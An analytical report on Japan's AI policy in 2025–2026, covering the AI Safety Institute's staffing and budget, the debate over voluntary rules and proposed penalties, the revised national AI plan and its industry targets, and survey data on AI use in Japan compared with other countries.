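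The government itself has criticized AISI's work. In April, the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) said that AISI lacked the staff and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate AI models itself. It had paid NEC and other companies to develop a tool that checks AI for harmful output, then published the tool under its own name. AISI also didn't check models for hidden back doors or for attempts to influence people's opinions. As a result, the paper concluded, it had produced only guides for companies. In January, the economy ministry's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) had also called AISI's safety and security work insufficient and blamed a lack of staff and money.

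Guides help companies that want to test their AI, but nobody outside those companies can tell from a guide whether a particular model is safe. Officials had no Japanese evaluation to rely on when a foreign developer released a new model.

In October 2025 AISI agreed with one such developer, the American company Anthropic, to share information on evaluations and develop tests. The Liberal Democratic Party wants developers to let AISI test their most advanced models before release, as the American institute does under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

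### The promise to double AISI's staff

In the first plan, the government promised to roughly double AISI's staff "immediately". Its benchmark was the UK institute, which had about 200 people and an initial budget of 100 million pounds (about 20 billion yen). According to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025), AISI had roughly 30 people, so doubling its staff would still leave it with less than a third as many people as the UK institute.

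The Cabinet Office compared three institutes in its April paper:

| Institute | Staff | Planned staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 31 | 60 in fiscal 2026, 100 by fiscal 2028 | 380 million yen (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) |
| UK institute | More than 200, including 90 specialists | 300 | 100 million pounds at the start |
| American institute (2024 figures) | About 30 | 80 | $10 million (about 1.5 billion yen) |

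More than three months after the promise to double its staff, AISI had hardly grown. Its 31 staff members include people who also work elsewhere, such as the director, Akiko Murakami, who is also chief data officer of an insurance group. Fiscal 2026 runs until March 2027, so the government could take more than a year to double the staff and still be on schedule. Prime Minister Takaichi's aim of 200 people has no deadline. AISI's overview from July 2026 contains no newer staff figure.

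AISI's budget has grown much faster. In its supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, the government set aside 8.8 billion yen to strengthen AISI, about 23 times the amount in the table. Part of this pays for outside research, including work on robots that operate alongside people. A supplementary budget is a poor way to pay permanent staff, and in April officials were still looking for a stable source of money. The Cabinet Office's budget summary of 19 December 2025 listed 24 billion yen for AI governance as a whole and 360.5 billion for developing AI.

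AISI may find it harder to hire the right people than to get funding. The UK institute has hired professors and former employees of Google and OpenAI. The ruling party wants AISI to be able to pay more than civil service salaries, which would help it compete for such people.

The Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend AISI 13 officials for one or two years. Three would handle administration, and only one would survey how people use and misuse AI. If all 13 came, AISI would still need about 16 more people to reach 60. Officials on such short loans may leave soon after learning the job.

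The American institute had only about 30 people in 2024, yet developers agreed to let it test their models before release. Access to new models and the skill to test them may help AISI more than another hundred employees would.

### The dispute over voluntary rules

Kyodo News reported in December 2025 that critics, whom it did not name, found the draft plan too vague about measures against misuse. Their criticism applies equally to the guidelines, which, like the plan, are not legally binding.

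The government defends this approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. It promises to review the guidelines continuously and, in principle, to revise the plan every year. A detailed law written in early 2025 could easily have missed AI agents that can plan and carry out cyberattacks, which became a major government concern in 2026.

The business group JANE supported the government's approach in its comments on the draft guidelines, agreeing that companies should take their own measures. But it argued that such a system depends on cooperation with industry, and that a comment period of about a week was too short for officials to learn what companies thought. It asked for about a month. The shorter period sped up the process but limited consultation.

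The government did revise the plan quickly, in less than seven months, but the guidelines support its argument less clearly. In July 2026 it still cited the December version of the guidelines, although by then it considered the risks much more serious.

The need for speed is a good reason to make rules easy to change, but not to let companies ignore them. A law could require developers to test for serious dangers and leave the details of the tests to guidelines that officials update every year. The need for speed doesn't justify vague rules either, because officials can be specific if they can correct mistakes within months.

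Voluntary rules also depend on companies' willingness to take part. By December 2025, 24 organisations had reported on their safety work under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework that Japan started in 2023. These reports can help careful companies learn from one another, but a company with a harmful product, such as an app that digitally undresses people in photographs, is unlikely to submit one.

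### What the second plan changed

In its April paper, the Cabinet Office still described Japan's approach as encouraging voluntary action, in contrast to the EU's binding rules. By July the government was less confident that this was enough. In the second plan, Japan's Cabinet Office writes that AI agents have made the risks "considerably more complex and serious", and makes several changes:

| Subject | First plan | Second plan |
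|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act | Use its existing powers | Review the Act itself |
| Article 16 | Study deepfakes and other misuse | Run studies in a more agile way |
| Cyberattacks | Improve the response to AI-related incidents | Use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses |
| AISI | Double the staff at once | Recruit specialists, with no number |
| Young people | No specific safety measure | Take "necessary measures" |
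| People harmed by AI | Advice on intellectual property | Advice on harm from AI in general |

The most detailed change is in cyber defence. *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a Jiji Press story carried by Japan Herald in June, linked the change to the rise of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. Both criminals and hospitals can use such a model to find unknown weaknesses in a hospital's software.

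The government wants to help defenders find these weaknesses first. Under a package called Project YATA-Shield, it warns operators of critical infrastructure to strengthen their defences, and it introduces new measures in fields such as finance before extending them to others. It will also use advanced AI to inspect important government systems, while AISI evaluates how good AI models are at hacking. On 6 November 2026 the government approved 10 billion yen from its reserves for cybersecurity, including inspections of its own systems, according to News On Japan's *Japan Approves 10 Billion Yen in Emergency Cybersecurity Funding* (2026).

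This addresses the complaint about vagueness better than anything in the first plan, because it gives officials specific tasks, which they now have the money to carry out. But it mostly protects computer systems and does little for someone whose face appears in a deepfake.

The government plans to expand public advice services for people harmed by AI and to help companies set up ways to handle complaints. It also promises guidelines on how existing law protects people when someone copies their voice without permission, and will consider whether the law needs to change. These measures could help a voice actor who doesn't know whether copying her voice is illegal. An adviser can explain her rights and tell her whom to contact, but can't force a company to remove a recording.

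The promise to young people is as vague as the measures that critics complained about in December. Seven ministries and agencies are to take necessary measures "as appropriate", but the government gives no examples, so parents can't tell whether to expect age checks, limits on companion chatbots, or only information leaflets.

The second plan also did not make anything binding on companies. The government only promised to review the law that could do so.

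### The proposal for penalties

That review soon led to proposals. In October 2026 the government was considering fines for companies that neglected to prevent cyberattacks or refused to cooperate with investigations, according to the South Korean news site iNews24, which cited the Yomiuri newspaper. The site added that critics considered the existing law ineffective because it had no penalties.

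On 11 November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a more detailed draft. Under it, companies whose AI exceeded a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures and report to the state, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Officials could recommend changes and then order them, and companies that disobeyed would face penalties.

A government panel outlined the bill on 27 November, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* that officials could inspect companies' premises, companies could face penalties of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for disobeying an order, and individuals could face up to a year in prison. The rules would also apply to foreign developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

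A fine of 100 million yen is small for Google, and it would be difficult to inspect a developer whose engineers and computers are in California. Even so, the bill would give Japan the binding rules that critics say it lacks, at least for the most powerful AI. If its safety duties covered sexual images, the government could order a company like X to act instead of waiting for a reply.

However, the apps that officials studied in 2025 might fall below the performance threshold, because making a fake nude picture does not require especially powerful AI. Their makers would then face no new duties under this part of the bill, and officials would still depend on advice and other laws to stop them. The Diet also has to pass the bill before any of the penalties can apply.

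## The second plan and the targets for industries

The government replaced its first AI plan in July 2026, after less than seven months. It still wants nearly everyone to use AI, but most of the new measures are for organisations. The numerical targets that followed in late 2026 are for companies, hospitals and machines.

### Why the government rewrote the plan

In the second plan, Japan's Cabinet Office attributes the rewrite mainly to the rise of AI agents. Until recently, people mostly used AI by chatting with it, for example to draft a document. An agent can plan a task, carry it out, check the result and correct its own mistakes. Organisations abroad had begun to run whole operations with agents, and the government thought that a country's skill in using them would now affect its economy and defence.

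The government also wrote that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind "other growing countries" in AI usage rates and private investment. It did not specify whether it meant use by people or by companies. The communications ministry's survey of early 2025 supports the claim for use by people. But by early 2026 Japan's individual usage rate had risen by 32 points to 58.8 percent. The gaps with the United States and China must have narrowed, because neither country's rate had room to rise that much.

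These reasons explain the new plan's content better than its timing. On 19 December 2025, four days before the cabinet adopted the first plan, Prime Minister Takaichi had already ordered a fuller version by the summer. A Cabinet Office paper from April 2026 shows that five working groups met 18 times in February and March to prepare it. They covered investment targets, changes to rules and institutions, training, human abilities in the age of AI, data, and the AI Safety Institute. None was about the public's use of AI.

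### From the June draft to the cabinet decision

The Cabinet Office dated its English draft 19 June 2026. Four days later the business group JANE submitted its comments and complained that the government had allowed less than a week for them. It asked for about a month, as it had after the similarly short consultation on the guidelines. JANE accepted that the law did not require a consultation, but argued that the government could not transform the whole of society with AI without working with industry.

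JANE wrote 25 comments despite the short deadline. The deadline was probably a bigger problem for small companies and members of the public, who don't have a policy department to read a 20-page draft.

JANE objected to the draft's term for AI agents, 自律行動型ＡＩ (roughly "autonomously acting AI"), which officials had paired with the English "Agentic AI". JANE thought "agentic" had no settled definition and suggested "Autonomous AI". Officials kept the English term and changed the Japanese one to match it. JANE also found 人間力, which the translators render as "people skills and humanness", too vague, but officials kept it.

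Later changes were more substantial. Between the expert panel's version and the one for ministers, the Cabinet Office added a subtitle, investment projections and more help for small companies, including local networks and better AI knowledge at the organisations that advise them. The extra help partly addresses another of JANE's comments, that the main obstacle is a shortage of people who understand both AI and the workplace.

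The sentence about almost all citizens using AI stayed the same from the June draft to the final text.

The AI Strategic Headquarters approved the plan on 10 July. In remarks published by the prime minister's office, Takaichi named vertical AI (for specific industries) and physical AI (for robots and other machines) as the plan's pillars. She told ministers to write strategies for fields such as robotics, defence, and work with labour shortages. She did not mention how many people should use AI. The cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July, the date on the English translation.

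### What the second plan asks of people

In the first plan, the government wanted almost all citizens to be willing to try AI. In the second, it wants them to use AI routinely. The second aim is much more demanding, since someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 meets only the first. The government does not define "routinely". If it means every week, about 38 percent of respondents to the communications ministry's early 2026 survey were routine users. The second plan's English version also includes the phrase "almost all citizens", unlike the first's.

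The government listed 18 measures under this aim, but none helps people use AI in their private lives. They are for ministries, local governments, companies, researchers, the police and the armed forces, or they deal with data. The closest measure is in a different part of the plan, where the government says it will support all citizens in learning to use AI appropriately, mainly through schools. In the Japanese text for ministers, this included new guidelines for schools and the full-scale use of AI in language lessons, but neither is in the English version.

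In a footnote, the government said every citizen should aim for at least basic knowledge of AI and the ability to use it properly. This may be a better goal than a usage rate, since someone who believes every answer a chatbot gives counts as a user but lacks these skills. However, the government did not explain how it would measure how many people have reached this level.

The number of measures is a rough guide to where the government's attention went:

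| Policy | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| "Adopt AI" | 15 | 18 |
| "Create AI" | 17 | 26 |
| "Enhance AI Trustworthiness" | 12 | 17 |
| "Collaborate with AI" | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 63 | 80 |

Both totals include a few measures that appear twice. More than half of the additional measures are for developing AI, and only three are for using it.

The plan's main new idea about using AI is "AI transformation", or AX, which means that every organisation should rethink how it works and makes decisions on the assumption that it has AI. A city employee can start using a chatbot alone to draft a letter, which saves a few minutes. Under AX, the city might instead have an AI agent process ordinary childcare applications from start to finish, while employees handle the difficult cases. Only the city's managers can reorganise the office in this way.

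AX could make the usage rate a worse measure of how much AI matters in Japan. A care worker might rely all day on software that writes patient records and a robot that helps lift people, yet never open a chatbot. The communications ministry might then not count her as a user in its survey.

The government also wants people to avoid "excessive dependence on AI that leads to shallow thinking", and it plans offline lessons so that children don't lose abilities they need. This concern is sensible, but it conflicts with judging success by how many people use AI, because a student who asks AI to check an essay and a student who asks it to write the essay each count as one user.

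### No target for the population

The last chapter of the second plan repeats the first plan's promise that the Headquarters will set "appropriate benchmarks" and monitor progress. Neither the Japanese text for ministers nor the English translation of the adopted plan lists any benchmarks or includes 50 percent, 80 percent or any other target for the population. The evidence for the 80 percent goal is therefore still Kyodo's and Jiji's reports of the draft from December 2025.

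The only estimate of the effect of wider AI use is in a footnote. The government expects faster adoption of AI to add 0.2 percentage points to the growth of total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces with a given amount of labour and capital. This is a forecast that no ministry is required to meet.

The benchmarks are missing partly because the government had not yet decided what they should measure. In the Japanese text, they are meant to help bring about a "concrete picture" (具体像) of the country the plan aims for. On 10 July, Takaichi was still asking ministers to speed up work on such a picture.

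That task went to the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, which the cabinet created on 20 October. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, had announced on 7 July that an older council on digital reform would become the new body, with its secretariat at the Digital Agency, according to the prime minister's office. The council has 13 seats for ministers, but only eight people fill them because some hold several posts, 日本時事新聞 reported.

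At the council's first meeting, on 22 October, Kihara asked Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for AI and digital reform, to describe by the end of the year what government, industry and daily life should look like in 2030. The prime minister's office published the instructions. Four days after the meeting, officials showed the expert panel some first examples of such descriptions, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The government was still deciding what benchmarks to use, almost a year after first promising them. Working groups were to discuss indicators and changes to the AI Promotion Act.

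One example was a public service that gives people the support they need without requiring them to apply. A widow might automatically receive a pension supplement because AI had identified her as eligible. She would benefit from AI without using it, so the usage rate would not change.

### The targets of November and December 2026

The government did set numerical targets in December 2026, but for industries. On 7 December the new council approved an action plan for sectors that are short of workers. Awani's *Jepun tetapkan sasaran penggunaan AI bagi sektor hadapi kekurangan tenaga kerja*, a Kyodo report in Malay, gives the main figures. Other goals were still at the planning stage:

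| Goal | Deadline | Status in early December | Starting level | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI nation after the United States and China | None given | Planned for the revised security documents | None given | Not specified |
| At least half of construction companies use AI | 2030 | Approved by the council | None given | Not specified |
| At least half of hospitals use AI | 2031 | Approved by the council | None given | Not specified |
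| Drivers spend 17 percent less time on loading and similar tasks | 2030 | Approved by the council | Fiscal 2024 level | Change in drivers' time |
| 10,000 self-driving vehicles in public transport | Fiscal 2030 | Approved by the council | None given | Vehicles in operation |
| 350,000 AI robots | 2030 | Draft, awaiting a cabinet decision | None given | Number of robots, not defined |
| AI and digital reform principles | End of 2026 | Planned | Does not apply | Does not apply |

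**Third place in the world.** *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China*, a Jiji Press report, says the government showed the ruling Liberal Democratic Party an outline of the economic parts of its new security documents on 25 November, and the party broadly approved it. The outline includes heavy investment in automated driving and physical AI. How close Japan is to third place, behind the United States and China, depends on the measure. Britain attracted $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024. Japan's goal of 1 trillion yen (about $6.4 billion) would bring in less than that each year if spread over two years or longer. Germany had more than twice Japan's usage rate in early 2025. Japan might do much better in a ranking of robot makers. Without an agreed measure, the government can choose a favourable one later.

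The targets for construction companies and hospitals use the same percentage but differ greatly in size. Japan has about 8,000 hospitals, so 4,000 would have to use AI by 2031. It has about 480,000 licensed construction companies, many with only a few employees. If the target covers all of them, some 240,000 would have to use AI by 2030. If the government counts only larger companies, the target would be far easier to meet.

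The best available hint about the starting level comes from the expert panel's October meeting. According to 日本時事新聞, 8.9 percent of organisations in health care, nursing care and welfare had introduced or used generative AI, as had 12.4 percent in logistics and transport. If hospitals started at 8.9 percent, the share would have to grow more than fivefold in about five years to meet the target. But they probably start higher, because the sector also includes care homes and small clinics, and the figure leaves out older kinds of AI, such as programs that look for tumours in X-rays. If those programs count towards the target, some hospitals may have met it years ago.

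The target of deploying 350,000 AI robots by 2030 comes from a draft action plan for the growth strategy, which the government presented on 8 December. The cabinet is expected to adopt the plan by the end of the year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Deploying 350,000 AI Robots by 2030* (2026). The plan will cover 55 products and technologies, with investment targets for fiscal 2027 to 2031.

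Jiji described the robots as controlled by AI but did not explain what a machine must be able to do to count. Japanese factories already have more than 400,000 industrial robots. Manufacturers could reach the target without installing many new machines if an old welding robot counted after a software update, but 350,000 in four years would be extremely ambitious if only new robots that can move around and handle unfamiliar objects counted.

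**Self-driving vehicles.** The 10,000 vehicles are easier to count, although the government would have to decide whether a bus with a safety driver qualifies. In July, Kihara wanted public bodies to be able to buy self-driving vehicles together, which would give manufacturers larger orders and could help reach the target.

### Reform principles and 16,000 rules

In October, Kihara asked for the reform principles by the end of the year. In early December, the government presented a plan to write them, as part of the council's interim report. The principles are to guide all ministries and agencies, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles* (2026). The interim report calls for redesigning rules on AI, with humans making the final decisions and bearing final responsibility.

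Officials will also review more than 16,000 regulations and ordinances to see whether AI could do checks that now require a person to be present or inspect something visually. According to Awani's version of the Kyodo report, the council agreed to complete this review by March, but according to Jiji Press, the government plans only to present a policy for the review by March 2027. Jiji's version is more plausible, because officials would otherwise have to assess more than 100 rules a day.

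This work could matter more to companies than a percentage target. A construction company has little reason to buy an AI system that finds cracks in a bridge if the law still requires an engineer to inspect every part by eye. JANE gave a similar example from law. Under a government guide from April 2026, a company that offers AI legal analysis without a lawyer's judgement may be practising law illegally. JANE pointed out that tax accountants and insurance agents face the same problem, and wanted the government to keep reviewing whether such interpretations still make sense.

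How much labour the changes save will depend on what "final decision" means. In the second plan, Japan's Cabinet Office lists three ideas under discussion:

- **Human in the loop:** a person takes part directly as the AI does the task.
- **Human on the loop:** a person designs and monitors the process, and the AI does the task.
- **Human in the lead:** a person uses AI as a tool and keeps the initiative.

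An engineer who has to confirm every crack saves less time than one who only monitors the system. But an engineer who approves hundreds of AI reports a day may stop reading them, and would then be responsible for decisions she hadn't really made. JANE asked the government to define when and how often a person must step in under each approach. Until companies know this, they can't tell whether AI would reduce their workload.

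### Targets for organisations and targets for people

A target for organisations gives a tiny company the same weight as a huge one. Imagine ten construction companies, one with 1,000 employees and nine with ten employees each. If only the large one uses AI, 10 percent of the companies use it, although 92 percent of the employees work there. If five small ones use it instead, the group meets the target of half, but fewer than 5 percent of the employees work at a company with AI. The target therefore gives the government a reason to help small companies, which is reasonable if they are the ones falling behind, but it is a poor measure of how many workers AI affects.

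The count is a poor measure of how many people within an organisation use AI. A hospital with 600 nurses might count as a user because one employee has a chatbot subscription. At the end of 2025 every ministry had some generative AI, so the government's rate by this measure was 100 percent. But in the survey of August and September 2026, only about 48 percent of the employees who replied used GENAI every week.

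A target for the share of people who use AI doesn't count AI that works in the background, such as a program that warns a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs. A 90-year-old patient can benefit from this program without learning to use a chatbot. A target for hospitals is more useful to someone like her than the 80 percent goal, which might only lead people to pressure her to try something she doesn't want.

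The government also has more influence over organisations than over individuals. It sets the fees that hospitals can charge, buys a large share of construction work and can change the rules for both industries, but it has no comparable way to make retired people use AI at home. The targets for industries are therefore more realistic than the goal for the population, but they can't replace it because they don't reach people without a job.

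Both kinds of target can encourage the use of AI for its own sake, as Arisa Ema warned the expert panel in November 2025. A construction company could meet the new target by buying subsidised software that its employees never use. The government could prevent this by counting only companies that regularly use AI for a particular task, such as planning work schedules.

The action plan also has targets for results. According to Awani, the government wants AI to take over work equal to that of 25,000 technical and 23,000 administrative employees in construction by 2030. By 2031, it wants to cut both staff turnover among nurses and other health professionals and average overtime in nursing care by 30 percent. These targets are close to what several panel members had asked for, because they concern workload instead of the number of users.

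But they are harder to link to AI. Nurses may stay longer because their pay has risen, and truck drivers may spend less time loading because a warehouse has bought better pallets. Recorded overtime could also fall if care workers stopped reporting it. The construction figure is an estimate of work that people no longer do, so someone has to judge how long it would have taken.

The government could partly address this problem by comparing similar hospitals with and without AI over the same years. If turnover fell by 30 percent in both groups, AI would probably not be the reason. Officials would need to collect data on turnover and overtime before most hospitals adopt AI, since they can't reliably reconstruct a starting level in 2031.

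## What surveys in 2026 show about AI use

In early 2026, 58.8 percent of the people the communications ministry surveyed in Japan had used generative AI, up from 26.7 percent a year earlier. The ministry released the figure on 24 July 2026 with its white paper, announced in *Publication of "2026 Report on the Current State of Information and Communications"* (2026). The rate had therefore passed the draft's first goal of 50 percent within about two months of the cabinet's decision on the first plan. But about a fifth of the rise came from a change in who answered the survey.

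### How the ministry's survey changed

The communications ministry ran the survey online in January and February 2026, a year after the previous one. It received answers from 1,236 people in Japan and 624 each in the United States, Germany and China. It again used a survey company's panel with equal age groups and asked the same question about whether people had ever used generative AI.

The ministry added people aged 15 to 19 to its survey in all four countries. In Japan, 91.7 percent of them had used generative AI, more than in any other age group. They made up a sixth of the Japanese sample but are only about 7 percent of Japan's people aged 15 to 69. The ministry notes that without them, Japan's usage rate was 52.2 percent. Among the ages surveyed before, the rate rose by 25.5 points, compared with 32.1 when the teenagers are included.

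If each age group were weighted by its actual population, the rate would be about 54 percent for people aged 15 to 69 and 51 percent for those aged 20 to 69.

The figure for teenagers may be too high. In a Children and Families Agency survey from November and December 2025, 46.2 percent of high school students who used the internet had used generative AI, according to Jiji Press' *46 Pct of Japanese High School Students Use Generative AI* (2026). The ministry's group also includes 18- and 19-year-olds who have left school, but even if all of them had used AI, the agency's result would imply a rate of only about 68 percent for the group. Different wording may explain some of this gap, but teenagers who join an online survey panel are probably also more interested in new software than their classmates. If the rate for the youngest group had been 68 percent, the ministry's overall rate would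 have been about 55 percent.

### Who uses AI, how often and for what

The share of people who had used generative AI rose in every age group. The last column is that share multiplied by the proportion of users who used it at least once a week.

| Age | Had used it, early 2025 | Had used it, early 2026 | Rise | Used it weekly, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | Not surveyed | 91.7% | – | 66% |
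| 20s | 44.7% | 78.2% | 33.5 points | 54% |
| 30s | 23.8% | 56.3% | 32.5 points | 37% |
| 40s | 29.6% | 49.0% | 19.4 points | 32% |
| 50s | 19.9% | 44.2% | 24.3 points | 25% |
| 60s | 15.5% | 33.5% | 18.0 points | 16% |

In the previous survey, people in their 30s unexpectedly used AI less than people in their 40s. The latest survey doesn't show this dip, so it was probably due to chance, and AI use among people in their 30s probably rose by less than the measured 32.5 points.

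Nearly all the growth came from chatbots and other text services, which 55.0 percent of respondents had used, up from 24.0 percent. Only 16.3 percent had used AI for images or video, and no other type of service reached 10 percent.

The ministry also asked what people used AI for, and 33.7 percent said they regularly used it to understand information. Another 19.7 percent had done so a few times. Regular use was less common for writing and correcting documents (20.1 percent), everyday decisions (14.6 percent), coming up with ideas (14.4 percent) and translation (13.7 percent). Only 4.9 percent regularly used it for programming or data processing.

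Young people use AI for more things than older people do. Among those aged 15 to 19, 29.1 percent regularly used it for studying and 25.7 percent for everyday decisions. Among people in their 60s, the figures were 2.4 and 4.4 percent.

### Other measures of AI use

Several other organisations measured AI use at around the same time, and their results range from 22.5 to 56.3 percent.

| Measure | Date | People covered | What counts | Result |
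|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications ministry | January–February 2026 | Ages 15–69 | Ever used | 58.8% |
| Communications ministry, without teenagers | January–February 2026 | Ages 20–69 | Ever used | 52.2% |
| Consumer Commission | February 2026 | Ages 10 and over | Uses it | 55% |
| Nippon Research Center | June 2026 | Ages 20–69 | Ever used | 56.3% |
| Nippon Research Center | June 2026 | Ages 20–69 | Currently uses it | 50.4% |
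| Microsoft | January–March 2026 | Population estimate | Used it in the period | 22.5% |

The Nippon Research Center has asked about generative AI four times a year since 2023. *Generative AI Use on the Rise* (2026), published by Nippon.com on 11 November, reports that 56.3 percent of respondents used it in the centre's June survey. The centre doesn't survey teenagers, so this figure should be compared with the ministry's 52.2 percent, which excludes them, rather than with the ministry's higher overall figure. Use had probably risen by a few points in the four or five months between the surveys.

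The two surveys disagree more about age. The centre found that 68 percent of people in their 20s and 45 percent of those in their 60s had used AI, a gap about half as large as in the ministry's results. The later date of the centre's survey may explain part of its higher figure for older people. It can't explain the lower figure for people in their 20s, because the number of them who have ever used AI can't fall as the same people are asked again later, so the panels or the questions must differ too.

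The centre also asked whether people currently used generative AI, and about one in ten of those who had tried it no longer did.

The Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, got its 55 percent figure from a screening survey meant to find AI users to question in more detail. The survey covered 30,001 people, according to *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大*. Its sample was far larger than the ministry's and had no upper age limit, but it was also recruited online, so it missed people who are offline.

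Microsoft's estimate is much lower because it is based on anonymised data on the use of the company's own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population, rather than on people's answers. It leaves out people who tried AI long ago, but that explains only part of the difference, since about half of the ministry's respondents used AI at least once a month. Microsoft may also miss much of what people do on phones, and survey panels may contain too many enthusiasts.

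The two methods give opposite results for Japan and China. In slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office cites Microsoft's figures of 31.3 percent for the United States and 16.4 percent for China. Japan was 48th in the world and China 59th. Japan was six points ahead of China by Microsoft's estimate but 35 points behind in the ministry's survey. Microsoft probably has little data on the use of Chinese apps, and the ministry's Chinese panel may consist mostly of people who like technology, so neither figure is a good basis for judging the gap between the two countries.

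Microsoft's data also show that AI use in Japan grew quickly, with the third-fastest growth since the first half of 2025 among the countries covered.

### Whether Japan reached the 50 percent goal

The ministry's survey is the fairest test of the draft's goals because Kyodo and Jiji compared the goals with it. By that test, Japan reached the 50 percent goal. Among people aged 20 to 69, the group behind the original 26.7 percent figure, the result was only just above 50 percent, with a margin of error of about three points. The Nippon Research Center's June result makes it more certain that the rate for this group has passed 50 percent.

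If the goal covers the whole population, Japan had not reached it in early 2026. The ministry's results imply about 43 million users aged 15 to 69, and younger children would add about one million. For half the population, or 62 million people, to have used AI, about 60 percent of people aged 70 or over would need to have used it, almost twice the share among people in their 60s. If the share among people aged 70 or over was half that of people in their 60s, about 40 percent of the whole population had used AI.

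Japan was also well short of 50 percent in weekly use, at about 38 percent.

### The gap with other countries

The communications ministry publishes results by age for all four countries, which makes it possible to leave out the teenagers everywhere:

| Country | Ages 20–69, early 2025 | Ages 20–69, early 2026 | Rise | Ages 15–69, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 26.7% | 52.2% | 25.5 points | 58.8% |
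| Germany | 59.2% | 71.1% | 11.9 points | 75.6% |
| United States | 68.8% | 74.4% | 5.6 points | 75.6% |
| China | 81.2% | 93.1% | 11.9 points | 93.6% |

Japan was still last, but it had gained on all three. Its gap with the United States shrank from 42 points to 22.

This is consistent with the statement by Japan's Cabinet Office in the second plan that the gap had widened by 2025. That statement matches the survey from early 2025, which was still the latest published when the cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July, ten days before the new results came out.

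The communications ministry must have had the new results by mid-July, because it was about to publish them, but the plan doesn't use them. The Cabinet Office's slides from the same month use even older data. One of their main points is that Japan's usage rate is 9.1 percent, a figure from the fiscal 2023 survey.

Japan remains further behind in how often people use AI. The ministry found that 29.9 percent of AI users in Japan used it almost every day, compared with 42.5 percent in China, 45.5 percent in Germany and 47.9 percent in the United States. Among everyone surveyed, including non-users, about 38 percent used AI weekly in Japan, compared with 58 percent in both Germany and the United States and 81 percent in China.

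### How many companies use AI

The ministry's figure for companies rose almost as much as its figure for people. In early 2026, 86.4 percent of the Japanese companies it surveyed used generative AI for at least one type of work, up from 55.2 percent. That is close to the figures for the United States (90.9 percent) and Germany (91.6 percent), but further below China's (98.1 percent).

In a much larger survey by the research firm Teikoku Databank in March 2026, only 34.5 percent of the 10,312 companies that responded used generative AI, according to a Kyodo News report of June 2026. The share was 63.6 percent for companies with more than 1,000 employees and 29.6 percent for those with five or fewer.

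The main reason for the difference is how the communications ministry chose its 515 Japanese respondents. They were managers at companies with at least ten employees that had already begun to digitalise their work. About two thirds worked for large companies, although the great majority of Japanese companies are small. The ministry also excluded 38 respondents when it calculated the 86.4 percent, because they didn't know their company's policy on AI. If none of their companies used AI, the figure would be 80 percent.

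Company size doesn't fully explain the gap, because even Teikoku Databank's largest companies were more than 20 percentage points below the ministry's average. Some of the managers the ministry surveyed may have counted their company as a user because a few employees used a chatbot. Only 68.9 percent of those surveyed said their company had a policy of using generative AI, either actively or in limited areas.

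Teikoku Databank's 34.5 percent is the better estimate for Japanese companies in general. The ministry chose companies in much the same way in both years, so its survey is more useful for showing change. The share with a policy of using AI rose from 56 to 74 percent among large companies and from 34 to 58 percent among small and medium-sized ones.

The ministry also found that about 71 percent of companies used AI to help write minutes and emails, and about 60 percent used it in sales. But no more than 12 percent had reorganised any one type of work around AI, which the government's second plan calls "AI transformation".

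### Did the plan cause the rise?

Most of the government's measures came too late to explain the increase between early 2025 and early 2026.

| Measure | Start | Timing relative to the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Revised school guidelines | December 2024 | Before the 2025 survey as well |
| AI Promotion Act | June to September 2025 | Several months before |
| First plan | 23 December 2025 | Up to ten weeks before |
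| GENAI trials across ministries | January 2026 | At the same time |
| Budget for fiscal 2026 | April 2026 | After |
| Free GENAI code | 24 April 2026 | After |
| Second plan | 14 July 2026 | After |

The first plan was in place for at most the last ten weeks of the roughly one-year period. Few people read such plans, and its measures had hardly begun. The AI Promotion Act had more time to have an effect and may have reassured some companies, but it didn't provide people with chatbots or lessons.

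Other countries had similar growth without Japan's plan, although they had AI policies of their own. The fairest comparison is with their growth a year earlier, when their level of use was closer to Japan's starting point. Between early 2024 and early 2025, use rose by 24.6 percentage points in Germany, 22.5 in the United States and 24.9 in China. Japan's use rose by 25.5 points over the following year.

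A rise of 25 percentage points is harder for a country where most people already use AI, so it helps to compare the number of users per non-user. In Japan this ratio tripled, from 0.36 to 1.09. A year earlier, it had grown by a factor of 2.7 in Germany, 2.6 in the United States and 3.4 in China. Japan's growth looks similar to growth in these countries, about one or two years later.

Price is one reason people in Japan use generative AI. Among users, 53.9 percent said they used it because it was free or cheap, the most common reason given. In the Consumer Commission's survey of users, *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026), more than half said they would stop if they had to pay. But price doesn't explain well why use grew when it did, because free chatbots were already available when the usage rate was 9.1 percent.

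Better AI products fit the timing of the growth more closely than the government's plan does. Citing Microsoft's report, the Cabinet Office links the growth to a large improvement in how well AI models handle Japanese, which made them useful for everyday and professional tasks. It doesn't mention the plan as a cause.

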